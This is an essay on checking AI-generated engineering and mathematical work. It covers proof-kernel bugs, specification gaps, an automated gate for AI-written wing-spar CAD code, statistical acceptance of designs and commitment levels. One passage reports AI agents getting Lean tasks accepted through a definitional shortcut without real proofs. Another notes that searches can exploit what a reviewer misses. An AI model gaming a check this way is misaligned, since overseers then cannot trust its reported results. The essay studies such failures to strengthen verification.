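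Even a proof depends on the program that checks it. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account of a failure in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it because of a bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers released a fix within an hour of that report. The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three soundness faults that AI adversarial testing exposed and the developers fixed.

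Programmers can fix faults like these permanently, and a kernel is small enough for many people to examine. A wrong specification is harder to catch because the checker is working correctly.

### When a design meets the specification but not the requirement

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) explains that a specification is never enough on its own, because the requirement concerns the world outside the machine and follows from the specification only when combined with assumptions about that world.

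In Jackson's example, the requirement is that a lift car stops level with the floor. The controller can't set the car's position directly, but it can switch off the motor when a sensor turns on, which happens when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car then coasts another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch short. If a worn brake let it coast 10 inches, the controller would still meet its specification, but the car would stop 1.75 inches above the floor, and passengers could trip.

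An accident in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows how much can depend on such an assumption. According to the official report, reproduced by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the Airbus A320 used its landing gear to detect whether it was on the ground. The wing panels that help slow the aircraft would open only if both main landing-gear legs were compressed or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both legs to be compressed. In rain and a crosswind, the aircraft touched down on its right leg. The panels and reverse thrust did not start to work until the left leg touched down, nine seconds and about 750 metres later. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died.

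The investigators named the crew's decisions, including landing with too strong a tailwind, as the cause and the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor. The logic worked as its designers intended, but in Jackson's terms it relied on the faulty assumption that an aircraft on the runway will promptly meet one of those conditions.

AI-written software has produced many smaller cases. In the example that opens *claimcheck* (2026), the requirement is to sort a list, but the specification demands only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. To catch such mismatches, the paper has one AI model describe the specification in plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare that description with the requirement. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a specification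 that gave the right result on every positive and negative test yet accepted none of the inputs that the requirement called for. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), one group of AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without really proving them.

A stronger checker doesn't remove this problem. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested two ways of checking an AI system's proofs about games. Both rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and the one based on Lean also caught several faults that the simpler checker missed. But neither caught the errors the researchers had planted in the rules of the modelled game, or the statements that referred to the wrong goal. Deriving the specification from the design can hide errors too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), which studied specifications written with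 the code in view, warns that if a faulty program passes, the specification may just describe what that program does.

People can find such errors by looking for counterexamples. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a library of statistical proofs in Lean, reports that three false target statements survived several rounds of AI self-review before a human constructed cases in which they failed. The paper recommends that a person review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it.

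Tan shows how much the gap can cost with a comparison between an AI process behind a gate and the process it replaces. Suppose the checker is sound, and rejected cases go to a fallback that performs as well on them as the old process would have. The change in the share of deliverables that meet the requirement is then

P(E) × (*q* − γ),

where P(E) is the share of cases in which the gate admits the AI's design, *q* is the share of those cases that the old process would have got wrong, and γ is the share of admitted designs that meet the specification but not the requirement.

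For example, suppose the gate admits 60% of designs and the old process would have got 4% of those cases wrong. If γ is 1%, the new process does better by 1.8 percentage points. If γ is 6%, it does worse by 1.2 points, even though the checker never makes a mistake. The formula applies only to recurring work, where these probabilities are meaningful, and Tan notes that γ may be difficult or impossible to estimate exactly. Still, the formula shows that installing a flawless checker can lower quality if the specification is poor.

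### Work that stays with ordinary tools

Tan divides an engineering job into units of work, each small enough that one arrangement suits the whole unit. An AI-generated design goes through an automatic gate only where a suitable checker already exists. The gate is most useful when a design is hard to produce but easy to measure, as with a program that draws a complicated part.

Comparing a stress of 171 MPa with a limit of 184 MPa is different, because a checker would have to make the same comparison to verify an AI system's answer. Tan leaves such units to established tools, along with any others where a proven tool already does the work and AI would add nothing worthwhile. Some units involve no AI, and someone records this. The scheme also allows statistical gates for recurring work, and units in which an authorised person accepts an AI draft or decides with AI advice.

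Keeping an established solver doesn't guarantee a useful answer. The solver may solve its equations correctly, have a long record of successful benchmarks and even be formally qualified, but the engineer may still have constrained the wrong end of the part. Tan therefore treats choosing the model as a separate unit of work.

Before work starts, each unit has a record of its requirement, its checking method, any fallback and the conditions its guarantee depends on. Tan marks the record "READY" when every condition has adequate support. This means that the unit can run as planned, but its result can still show that the design fails.

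### A wing spar behind a gate

A spar is a main beam that runs along a wing. Tan's case study, done entirely on a computer, concerns a tapered aluminium spar segment 2.4 metres long, fixed at the root and loaded at the free tip. Wide strips called flanges run along its top and bottom, joined by a vertical plate called the web. The web has four holes to save weight and three stiffeners to brace it.

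Tan divided the analysis into 17 units of work. One used AI whose output had to pass an automatic gate, six used established tools, and ten relied on human judgement. Before any generation began, Tan fixed the requirements, acceptance rules and tool versions, and recorded hashes of the main files. All 17 units were READY.

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the CAD program in about 40 seconds. It worked in a new session without access to the checker's code, an engineer-approved reference program or any results. The gate ran the program, opened the resulting geometry file in a separate process and made 23 checks, including the number of surfaces, the position of each hole and the total area. Positions had to be correct to a thousandth of a millimetre. The design passed all 23 checks on the first attempt, and Tan used it unmodified. If it had failed, the model would have had two more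 attempts. If those had also failed, the work would have stopped unless an engineer's own program passed the same gate.

The tests of the gate itself matter more than this score. Tan had run 32 cases through it beforehand, 25 of them with a stated expected result and seven simply for the record. All 25 came out as expected:

| Type of case | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct geometry, including one part built by a different method | 4 | Admitted |
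| Deliberately altered geometry | 15 | Rejected |
| Programs that tried something forbidden, such as using the network | 3 | Rejected |
| Programs that crashed, ran out of time or produced two files | 3 | Recorded as failed generation |

One altered program moved a hole by one millimetre. Another printed the correct overall dimensions but put a hole in the wrong place, so it would have passed a checker that relied on the program's own output. These tests are good evidence that the gate is sound, but they don't prove it, because all 15 alterations were faults that somebody had thought of. The single success is also very little evidence of how often Opus 5.5 would succeed on other parts.

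Even a perfect automatic check would have covered only the geometry, not whether it suited the analysis. Tan judged that in person. After that, no AI-generated design or code entered the calculations. Established software divided the shape into elements, prepared 21 analyses and solved them all without a recorded error or warning.

### Waiting for the stress to settle

A stress solver divides a part into small elements, and its answer depends on their size. Engineers therefore repeat the calculation with smaller and smaller elements until the answer almost stops changing, which they call *mesh convergence*.

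Measuring a circle with straight sticks works in a similar way. For a circle one metre across, six sticks laid end to end inside it give a length of 3.00 metres, 12 shorter ones give 3.11, and 24 give 3.13, approaching 3.14. The measured length of a jagged coastline instead keeps growing, because shorter sticks fit into more of its inlets.

NAFEMS's *The Importance of Mesh Convergence* explains that a perfectly sharp internal corner has, in theory, infinite stress in most situations. The calculated stress there rises without limit as the elements shrink, so any figure depends only on the element size at which the engineer stopped. A coarse mesh often gives a plausible but meaningless number. To detect this, NAFEMS recommends running the analysis with at least three different meshes, unless two already agree.

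*On the Detection of Stress Singularities in Finite Element Analysis* tested formal rules for spotting false stress values and reports that the rules rejected all 265 stresses calculated at 32 points where the true stress was infinite. Because all of those values were false, they can't show how often the rules would reject a good one.

Tan used three meshes, with 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements. Each step roughly halved the width of an element. Under the rules fixed in advance, a stress could change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes, and a buckling result by no more than 1%. The solver gave these results under the largest load:

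| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Required value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web stress | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | At most 462 MPa | Converged and within the limit |
| Flange stress | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | At most 469 MPa | Not converged |
| Stiffener stress | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | At most 462 MPa | Not converged |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | At least 1.5 | Passed |

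The percentages give the change as a share of the fine-mesh value. The flange stress rose by 35% relative to the medium-mesh value. Both figures for the flange are far above the 5% tolerance.

At 246.5 MPa, the flange stress was only 53% of the stress at which the metal yields. The software still did not pass it, because the rule required the stress to be both below the limit and converged. The result was the same for all four stress criteria, which covered two load levels in each direction. Tan then referred them to engineering judgement. This outcome does not show whether the spar is safe.

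The stress would have to almost double to reach the limit, but three more refinements could take it well past it. If each further halving of the elements raised the stress by another 35%, it would reach about 333 MPa, then 449, then 606. Tan didn't establish whether the stress would keep rising like this. Until someone does, the 47% margin reflects the choice of mesh as well as the strength of the spar.

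The buckling factor had settled by the third mesh, falling from 4.853 to 4.840 and then by a smaller amount to 4.835. A factor of 4.835 means the load could grow to 4.835 times its applied value before the model buckled. The spar also passed easily in the opposite direction, with a factor of 12.086. Both results assume a perfectly shaped spar with no sideways support, so modelling the surrounding wing differently would change them.

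Tan took the same approach when comparing the standard analysis with a more detailed one that allows for large movements. The two agreed to within the required 5%, but Tan had decided beforehand that agreement would not be enough for a pass, because nobody had shown that the simplified connection between the load and the spar's tip remained valid when the tip rotated. This result therefore also needed engineering judgement.

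After the run, Tan classed 12 of the 17 units as passed and three as needing judgement. The other two were decisions made before the run, so they had no result to grade. The 12 include the unit that applied the acceptance criteria, which passed because it applied them correctly, even though that meant withholding four passes. "12 of 17 passed" would therefore be almost no evidence of the spar's strength.

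### The peak at the wrong end

Tan had expected a misleading stress at the root, where the model holds the spar completely rigid. The highest flange stress there rose from 255 MPa on the coarse mesh to 299 on the medium and 340 on the fine, with no sign of levelling off. The specification therefore left out the first 0.20 metres of the flange and used the highest stress in the rest.

In the run, that highest stress appeared at the other end, in the corner of the tip where the model applies the load through another rigid connection. Nobody had foreseen this, so the specification had no rule for it. Although Tan had properly approved the specification, it did not represent the requirement in part of the spar.

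COMSOL's *Singularities in Finite Element Models* describes the same difficulty in commercial work. A customer may demand that the stress "nowhere exceed" 70% of the yield stress, but the model shows an absurdly high peak at one point. Experienced analysts know they can safely ignore some of these peaks, but others are real.

After the verdicts were on record, Tan re-examined the flange, leaving out the last 0.20 metres at each end. The stress changed by only about 0.2%, from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa, which suggests that the problem was confined to the ends. The flange would have passed comfortably under a rule that excluded both ends.

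Tan didn't adopt that rule, although it might have been reasonable. A real wing carries load through fittings and neighbouring structure, and a perfectly rigid connection can create a stress peak that no real spar would have. But a pass is informative only if a bad design would probably have failed. With the tip left out, a spar that really was overstressed there would also have passed. If an author may leave out whichever region causes a failure, the rule can never reject anything.

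The change wouldn't have been enough to meet the stress criteria, because they required every part of the spar to converge, and the stiffener stress still changed by 13% after Tan left out the areas next to the flanges.

Tan proposes writing any improved rule as a new version and finalizing it before another run. This is better than changing the old verdict, but it doesn't completely restore the evidence, because the author now knows which rule would let the flange pass. It would be more convincing to model how the load actually enters the tip, or to ask an engineer who hasn't seen the results to write the new rule.

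An earlier version of the same analysis, from April 2026, lacked fixed rules and complete records. Tan later audited 22 items from it and found that none had all the evidence the framework requires. The original record presented some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence indicates that they were human judgements.

The October study is much better documented, but it covers only one run on one spar. Tan devised the framework, approved the specification, reviewed the gate's code and made all the engineering judgements, so no independent reviewer has looked for other gaps like the one at the tip. Nobody repeated the solver runs either. The study can't show that the spar is strong enough or that AI saved any time, because nobody loaded a real spar or timed an engineer doing the same work by hand.

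## How much evidence it takes to trust a check repeatedly

The gate in the wing-spar study could measure every hole in every file it received, but many requirements are too expensive to check on every design. For example, testing whether a bracket survives ten million cycles beside a motor that shakes it 50 times a second takes more than two days on a vibration rig and may ruin the bracket. A company that designs hundreds of brackets a year might test only a sample and accept or reject the rest using a cheap score built from wall thickness, solver stresses and perhaps an AI reviewer's opinion.

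Tan's framework allows this and calls it statistical admission. The gate accepts every design whose score is above a threshold, which the company sets by comparing scores with results from the expensive test. A statistical gate limits how often accepted designs turn out to be bad, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular bracket it accepts, as a deterministic gate would.

### When a score can stand in for the test

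The company first has to say which designs the result covers, such as printed aluminium motor brackets with rated loads between 500 and 2,000 newtons, and then draw its test sample from those designs. The sample must come from the generator the company will use, because calibrating a score on human-designed brackets shows only how well the score catches human mistakes. The designs must also be reasonably independent. Three hundred small variants of one bracket share most of its weaknesses, so testing them all adds little to testing a few.

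Each sampled design needs a trusted verdict, called a reference label. For the bracket, the label is the result on the vibration rig. If the labels came from the same AI model that contributes to the score, the company would be measuring how well the model agrees with itself.

Once the gate is in use, the company has to keep testing some accepted brackets and watch the acceptance rate. A customer with heavier motors, for example, could change the population of brackets without changing the score.

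Agreement between several AI models can be part of the score. Tan points out that errors the models share don't invalidate a properly calibrated gate. They make the score less informative, so the gate may have to reject more designs to reach the same error rate.

### Error rate and coverage

The *error rate among accepted designs* is the probability that a design breaks the specification, given that the gate accepted it. *Coverage* is the share of all designs that the gate accepts. In the notation of the previous section, they are

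η = P(not Ŝ | E) and coverage = P(E).

Here are five invented gates, each applied to the same 1,000 brackets, of which 100 would crack:

| Gate | Accepted | Bad designs accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted | Bad acceptances as a share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Accepts nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined | 0% |
| Very cautious | 10 | 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
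| Erratic | 10 | 5 | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Useful | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |

A company has to ask for both high coverage and few errors, because it could get high coverage by accepting every bracket, or few errors by accepting almost none and sending nearly all of them to the rig, which is what it was trying to avoid. The last column is misleading because the erratic gate looks slightly better there than the useful one, even though half the brackets the erratic gate accepts are bad.

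*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) credits earlier research on classifiers that may decline to answer with showing that a risk bound needs a coverage guarantee beside it. Tan asks for both at once:

P(η ≤ α and coverage ≥ *c*) ≥ 1 − δ,

where α is the highest acceptable error rate, *c* is the lowest acceptable coverage, and δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration sample leads the company to approve a gate that misses either target.

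Sending doubtful cases to a second check can raise coverage. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an AI judge passes uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining. The judge accepted more cases with both modes than with one, and the observed error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested. The method needs the model's internal scores, which many commercial models don't expose.

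### Counting clean cases

In the simplest case, the company fixes the gate in advance, puts *k* accepted brackets on the rig, and none of them cracks. If the true error rate is η and the brackets are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − η)ᵏ. A high error rate makes a clean run unlikely. The company can therefore rule out, at confidence 1 − δ, every error rate for which that probability is below δ. The highest rate that remains satisfies

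(1 − η)ᵏ = δ, so η = 1 − δ^(1/*k*).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Accepted designs tested, with no failures | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For large samples the bound is close to 3/*k*, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests. On a single vibration rig, testing 299 brackets would take almost two years, and testing 2,995 would take 19 years.

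The 95% describes the procedure. If more than 1% of accepted brackets were bad, fewer than 5% of such experiments would produce 299 clean results. The 95% is not the chance that the next bracket is good.

If one bracket in 299 cracks, the bound rises to about 1.6%. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 brackets to support a bound of 1%. The company has to choose its plan before testing, because the stated confidence no longer holds if an engineer keeps adding brackets until the figures look good.

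Coverage also adds to the work. If the gate accepts 40% of designs, the generator must produce about 750 to yield 299 accepted ones, although only those 299 need testing on the rig. The coverage figure is also uncertain. If the error bound and the coverage bound may each be wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee that both hold falls to 90%. To restore it to 95%, the company could allow each bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which raises the number of clean tests from 299 to 368.

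Choosing a threshold on the same test results used to measure its errors can also invalidate the guarantee, because an engineer who tries 20 thresholds will tend to pick one that happened to let no bad bracket through. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives two remedies. One divides δ by the number of thresholds, so with 20 of them the chosen threshold needs 597 clean cases to support the 1% bound. The other chooses the threshold on one set of cases and measures its errors on a fresh set, which keeps the requirement at 299 but requires additional cases for choosing the threshold.

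### Why a new model restarts the count

The 299 clean results apply only to designs that one version of the generator produces and the gate accepts. Suppose the old version's bad brackets usually had arms that were too thin, which the score detects. A new version might make fewer bad brackets, but those might have sharp internal corners, which the score ignores. A larger share of the accepted designs could then be bad, even though neither the gate nor the average design had got worse.

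Tan therefore requires recalibration after any material change in the generator or the population. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge*, the guarantee covers the whole frozen process, from generating candidates to selecting an answer, so changing a step in between would also undermine it. With one rig and a two-year test, the company would probably replace its generator several times before it finished counting. The method is more practical when one generator version produces many hundreds of comparable designs and each test is quick and cheap.

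The old results are still some reason for optimism about a similar new version. But the formula doesn't determine how much credit to carry over, which requires judging how similar the versions are.

A one-off design has no such statistics. If only one bridge will be built to an unusual plan on unusual ground, nobody can say what share of bridges like it fail. Tan leaves such cases to deterministic checks, established tools and human judgement rather than inventing a subjective probability. None of the 17 units in the wing-spar study used statistical admission.

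### An AI-designed foundation for a floating wind turbine

The most ambitious recent claim for an inexpensive reviewer comes from offshore wind. In August 2026, researchers at Zhejiang University described The AI Engineer, a system that designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt (MW) turbine. A floating foundation is a moored hull that keeps the turbine upright where the sea is too deep for a fixed base.

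A language model coordinates the work, but conventional engineering programs do the calculations. The model first turns written requirements into a space that the structure may occupy. A topology optimiser then removes material from lightly stressed regions and adds it to heavily stressed ones. The system scales the layout to the turbine's size, and a second optimiser adjusts the diameter and wall thickness of the steel members to reduce weight. A simulator called Zwind calculates how the turbine, hull, moorings and control system respond together to wind and waves.

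The design must meet hard limits throughout. For example, the platform may tilt no more than 5 degrees on average in operation and 10 degrees at most. If a member carries 5% more than its permitted load, the system changes the design and reruns that phase. It also has set responses to a failed mesh or a solver that stops without an answer.

An internal reviewer then scores each candidate out of 100. Steel use counts for 30% of the score and unit cost for 25%. Capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life count for 15% each. The developers calibrated the scoring on 11 real floating-wind projects. To pass, a candidate needs at least 85 overall and at least 60 on every item. Scoring takes two to five minutes because the reviewer runs no new simulations, so the system can screen thousands of candidates.

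The developers submitted the highest-scoring design (91 points) to the China Classification Society (CCS), which sets and applies technical rules for ships and offshore structures. After three rounds of questions and refinements, CCS granted approval in principle, an early-stage endorsement of the concept. The developers report that the design uses 8.1% less steel than TuQiang, a human-designed foundation for a turbine of the same size, and costs 8.1% less per unit of capacity.

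They also conclude from the certificate that a score of 85 from the reviewer faithfully predicts certification, so the system can now explore thousands more designs without sending each one to CCS.

### One pass in one trial

The certificate is a sample of one. If a share *p* of the designs that the reviewer accepts would win approval, the chance that a single attempt passes is *p*. One pass therefore rules out only pass rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. This is the first row of the zero-failure table, expressed as a pass rate instead of a failure rate. A reviewer whose choices failed half the time would have a 50% chance of producing the same result.

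The trial also tested the wrong part of the scale, because a design that scores 91 is little evidence about designs that just reach 85, where the gate's decisions are hardest. Nobody submitted a low-scoring design, so there is no evidence that CCS would have refused one, and it may well have approved it. The developers set 85 at the 90th percentile of the reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so roughly nine in ten of those approved projects scored less than 85.

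This is less odd than it sounds, because most of the score doesn't measure compliance. Steel use and cost make up 55% of it, while the approval dossier covered the general arrangement, stability, structural strength, fatigue and moorings. A foundation can use more steel than it needs and still be safe. Conversely, a candidate with the minimum of 60 for fatigue life and full marks elsewhere would score 94, three points more than the design that CCS approved.

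One approval can't show how much the reviewer contributed, because every candidate must also satisfy the solver's limits on strength, tilt and fatigue. Those limits are themselves a good reason to expect the designs to do well at CCS. The approval also can't separate the reviewer's contribution from the effect of the three rounds of review. The developers supplied further analyses and revised the design in response to CCS, so the approved version was not exactly the one that had scored 91.

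The search continues until a candidate satisfies the reviewer, so it can exploit whatever the reviewer overlooks, as an earlier section described for other scores that are quick to compute. The reference projects were human designs and didn't come from such a search, so even a perfect record on them would not show how reliable the reviewer is on this generator's designs.

### What the correlation and the 89% rest on

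As a second kind of evidence, the developers scored the same reference projects through a separate channel, based on the published rules of DNV, another classification society, and compared the results with the reviewer's. The rank correlation was 0.717, where 1 means both channels put the projects in the same order and 0 means no relationship. The scores differed by 3.9 points on average, and the developers report "high agreement" for 89% of projects.

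These comparisons rest on very few projects, apparently fewer than 11. Agreement on ten of 11 would be 91%, and on nine of 11 it would be 82%. The smallest sample that gives 89% is nine, with agreement on eight. Nine projects without ties can also produce a rank correlation that rounds to 0.717, which 11 projects without ties can't. Nine is an inference, since a larger sample, such as 18, would also fit both figures. If nine is right, the approximate 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation and 52% to nearly 100% for the agreement rate.

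Two scores agree if both are at least 60 and they differ by no more than 15 points. This is lenient, because a project could get 85 from the reviewer and 70 from the rules channel and still count as an agreement, although the first score passes the gate and the second falls well short. It is also peculiar, because two scores of 50 for a poor project would count as a disagreement. Correctly rejecting a bad design therefore never counts in the reviewer's favor, even though a gate is meant to reject bad designs as well as pass good ones.

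The developers ran the rules channel themselves, so its results are not a record of a regulator's decisions. They also ran it on the same projects they had used to calibrate the reviewer. A fair test would use projects that were not used to set the scores, including some that a classification society had rejected.

### The 8.1% steel saving

TuQiang is a demanding baseline in some respects. Seetao's *The world's largest single floating wind turbine empirical project has been launched* (2026) reports that TuQiang's research and design took more than two years and included many scale-model tests. TuQiang's chief engineer supplied the design data for the comparison, and one leader of The AI Engineer study is also TuQiang's chief scientist. The study team therefore had unusually good information about the baseline, but the comparison isn't independent.

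TuQiang entered construction on 20 May 2026, while the AI design had reached only approval in principle. The AI system doesn't yet produce weld maps or lifting plans, and it handles fabrication limits only approximately. Its developers leave detailed design to people. That work often adds steel for local reinforcement and connections, and an 8.8% increase would erase the saving.

Approval can also take a long time. Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026) describes a 17 MW floating wind turbine foundation from Dongfang Electric that received approval in principle from the China Classification Society (CCS) in September 2024. It took until 2026, and several rounds of redesign, for CCS to state that the detailed design met its rules.

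The materials may differ as well. According to People's Daily Online's *世界最大の単体容量を持つ浮体式洋上風力発電実証プロジェクト「図強号」が建造開始* (2026), TuQiang combines steel with concrete to reduce its use of steel, and should need less than 300 tonnes of steel per megawatt. The AI system's sizing step calculates weight from steel alone. If the AI-designed foundation is all steel, using less steel than a composite design would be remarkable and need explaining. If the developers compared it with an earlier, all-steel version of TuQiang, the saving may not apply to the foundation now under construction. A fair comparison would develop both designs to the same stage and count the concrete too.

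### What the certificate does show

Approval in principle is still worth having. According to the *AIP Novel Concept Cutsheet* from ABS, an American classification society, it confirms that a new concept complies with the intent of the most applicable rules, subject to a list of conditions for later work. Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle* describes it as a statement that there are no major obstacles to later certification, but warns that it doesn't guarantee regulatory approval.

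For The AI Engineer, the certificate is good evidence that a largely automated process can produce a foundation concept that outside specialists consider feasible. The specialists questioned the work and didn't depend on the internal score. The system's hashed records also helped the developers trace each question to the calculation behind the disputed figure. The certificate doesn't establish that the foundation would survive a typhoon, and the developers acknowledge that such a claim needs a full-scale prototype. They also acknowledge that breaking waves and other violent local loads need wave-tank tests or very expensive simulations.

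### An experiment that would test the reviewer

To test the reviewer, the developers would freeze the language model, the engineering programs and the scoring rules, then define a population of designs, such as 15 to 25 MW foundations for a range of Chinese sites. Each design should be the winner of its own search for a different site, because the system would select designs that way in use. Independent assessors would judge the designs without seeing their scores, and the developers would record each verdict on the design as first submitted.

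If 29 accepted designs all passed, the developers could say with 95% confidence that at most 10% of accepted designs would fail. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 designs, all passing. Some of the designs should score just above 85, because a sample of designs scoring only in the nineties would not test the threshold.

The assessors should also see designs that the reviewer rejected. If 18 of 20 high-scoring designs passed and so did 17 of 20 low-scoring ones, the score would be nearly useless for predicting approval, even though 18 out of 20 looks impressive by itself. The low-scoring group should include designs with poor fatigue life, and perhaps some with deliberate faults in the moorings or welds. The assessors would probably, and correctly, pass designs whose only fault was being expensive.

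Collecting these verdicts from real approvals would be slow. Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, reviews a little over 80 approvals in principle a year across all its work, so 29 for one type of foundation would be more than a third of its annual total. A panel of experienced surveyors could instead give shorter, blind reviews against the same rules. The developers would also have to check the panel by including past designs, some approved and some refused, whose outcomes the surveyors didn't know.

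## Commitment levels: how much proof a decision needs before it is hard to reverse

The floating wind foundation's approval in principle is a reasonable basis for starting detailed design but a poor one for cutting steel, because a mistake found after the steel is cut would cost far more. A decision's *commitment level* is how far it binds the people who make it, from free exploration to steps that nobody can undo.

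### What makes a decision hard to take back

Architecture 2.0 judges commitment by the cost of undoing a step, how far an error can spread, and who bears the consequences. The bracket company can delete a bad CAD file for nothing and scrap a printed bracket for perhaps $200, but recalling fifty thousand brackets could cost millions. An error spreads further when other things depend on the bracket. Moving a bolt hole by 5 millimetres takes seconds, but someone then has to change the motor housing, the assembly instructions and the spare parts. The consequences could also fall on people outside the company, such as a mechanic who had no say in the design and is injured when a bracket cracks in use.

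Even if a change is easy to undo, as software changes usually are, its effects may not be. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which a reused setting switched back on, and it began sending orders with no limit on their size. The firm couldn't take back the trades, and Architecture 2.0 puts the loss at about $440 million in 45 minutes.

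The people who bear the loss may not hear about the risk in time. Architecture 2.0's *What the Architect Owns* (2026) describes published methods that claimed to match cancer patients to the chemotherapy that would work for them. Two outside statisticians found that the analysis relied on mislabelled and shifted data, which made its predictions worthless. By the time anyone listened, clinical trials had enrolled 117 patients.

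### Five levels for one bracket

Architecture 2.0 defines five commitment levels for chip design. The bracket steps in this table are invented, and the evidence column adapts the book's requirements to them.

| Level | Step for the bracket | Evidence needed first | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Generate 400 shapes | Basic validity checks; a record of where each shape came from | Broad |
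| Experimental | Analyse the shapes, then print the best one and load it on a bench | Load cases, random seeds, a baseline, the rejected shapes, the uncertainty | Automation with review |
| Implementation | Replace the official drawing and change the printer settings | Tool checks, a repeat of earlier tests, signs that the printer can make the part reliably | Limited automation, behind gates that can refuse a change |
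| Integration | Move the bolt holes, which also changes the motor housing | Checks with several tools, proof that the parts still fit together, a security review | Advice only, or action after a person approves |
| Irreversible | Order tooling for fifty thousand brackets and sell them | An independent evidence ledger, a check that can reject the design, an audit trail | An accountable person decides |

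The commitment level depends on the consequences, so the same action can fall under different levels. Printing a bracket for bench testing is an experiment, but printing the same bracket as an emergency repair for a customer puts it straight into service, where it could hurt someone. A company that gives an AI agent general permission to "print brackets" authorises both.

The last step is especially expensive for chips. A software company can often fix a defect overnight, but Architecture 2.0 notes that a new version of a faulty chip costs millions of dollars and adds months of delay.

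Some critics consider this kind of scheme too conservative when the aim is to use more capable AI. According to the book, a design process can be highly automated during exploration and cautious near sign-off. This is persuasive for the first two rows, where mistakes have minor consequences, but less so for the last row, because a very reliable generator might eventually make better irreversible decisions than people do. A company would need a long record of such decisions to know that, and it rarely has one for expensive one-off steps.

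### The commitment rule

Architecture 2.0 condenses the scheme into a rule. A team may commit to candidate *x* at level *k* only if

valid(*x*) and *E*ₖ(*x*) ≥ *τ*ₖ and *ρ*ₖ(*x*) ≤ *ρ*ₘₐₓ,ₖ.

A valid candidate meets every fixed requirement, such as the position of the existing bolts. *E* is the evidence collected so far, and *τ* is the amount the level requires. *ρ* is the remaining risk, and *ρ*ₘₐₓ is the most the organisation will accept at that level. All three conditions must hold, so a bracket with the wrong bolt pattern fails even if it is light and thoroughly tested.

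The headset chip from the section on fidelity shows how the answer depends on *k*. The shared-memory design met its speed and power limits in the second estimate, which is enough for an experimental commitment, so the team can pay for a circuit-level study. Committing to an implementation takes more evidence. Nobody has yet checked the chip's area, detailed timing or sustained heat, and the 2.8-watt figure is an average, so peak power could be higher. The rules for sharing memory also need model checking.

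When a candidate falls short, the team can lower the claim, seek stronger evidence or reject the candidate. Suppose an engineer wants to replace the official bracket drawing, but nobody has repeated the bench test since the generator last changed the shape. The engineer could keep the new shape as an experiment, which lowers the claim to one the evidence supports, or repeat the test. If the bracket then yields below its rated load, the company should reject the new shape.

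Lowering the claim is often the easiest response, but it works only if the company then acts on the weaker claim. Calling a bracket "experimental" doesn't help if the factory still makes fifty thousand of them. Architecture 2.0 therefore treats a missing item as a reason to stop at the lower commitment level. An irreversible step doesn't happen without a decision by an accountable person, even if every test has passed.

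The team should also decide in advance what will trigger a request for stronger evidence. The book's triggers include a result outside the calibrated range, a failed tool check, a step that is hard to undo, and any effect on another team or product. Several of these do not depend on the generator's confidence.

### Are evidence and remaining risk the same thing?

The rule's separate conditions on evidence and remaining risk can amount to a single condition. Suppose the company measures its evidence by the probability *p* that the bracket is good. If a bad bracket would cost $20 million, the remaining risk is (1 − *p*) × $20 million. A limit of $0.5 million on that risk requires *p* to be at least 97.5%. Adding an evidence threshold of 95% would then have no effect, because every candidate that fails it also fails the risk limit.

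The conditions are different if "evidence" means a list of work the team must complete. Architecture 2.0 suggests this meaning by describing the single numbers as shorthand for checklists. Suppose the company runs every required test on 30 copies of a bracket, and one cracks. The list is complete, but the remaining risk is too high. Another bracket might be three times as thick as it needs to be, so its risk is probably low even though nobody has tested it on the vibration rig.

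Holding back the thick bracket makes sense despite its low estimated risk, because that estimate comes from the same people and models that could have overlooked something, such as the motor's vibration in the ledger example. Keeping both the evidence and risk conditions is worthwhile as long as the team measures evidence by listing completed work and risk by estimating what could still go wrong.

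### Working out a threshold from costs

The book calls its thresholds "policy and judgment choices" and gives no formula for them. A simple one comes from decision theory. Suppose committing to a good design gains *G*, committing to a bad one loses *L*, and not committing gains and loses nothing. With a probability *p* that the design is good, the average result of committing is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

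This is zero or more only if

*p* ≥ *L* / (*L* + *G*).

With invented figures for the bracket, the minimum probability rises steeply across the five levels:

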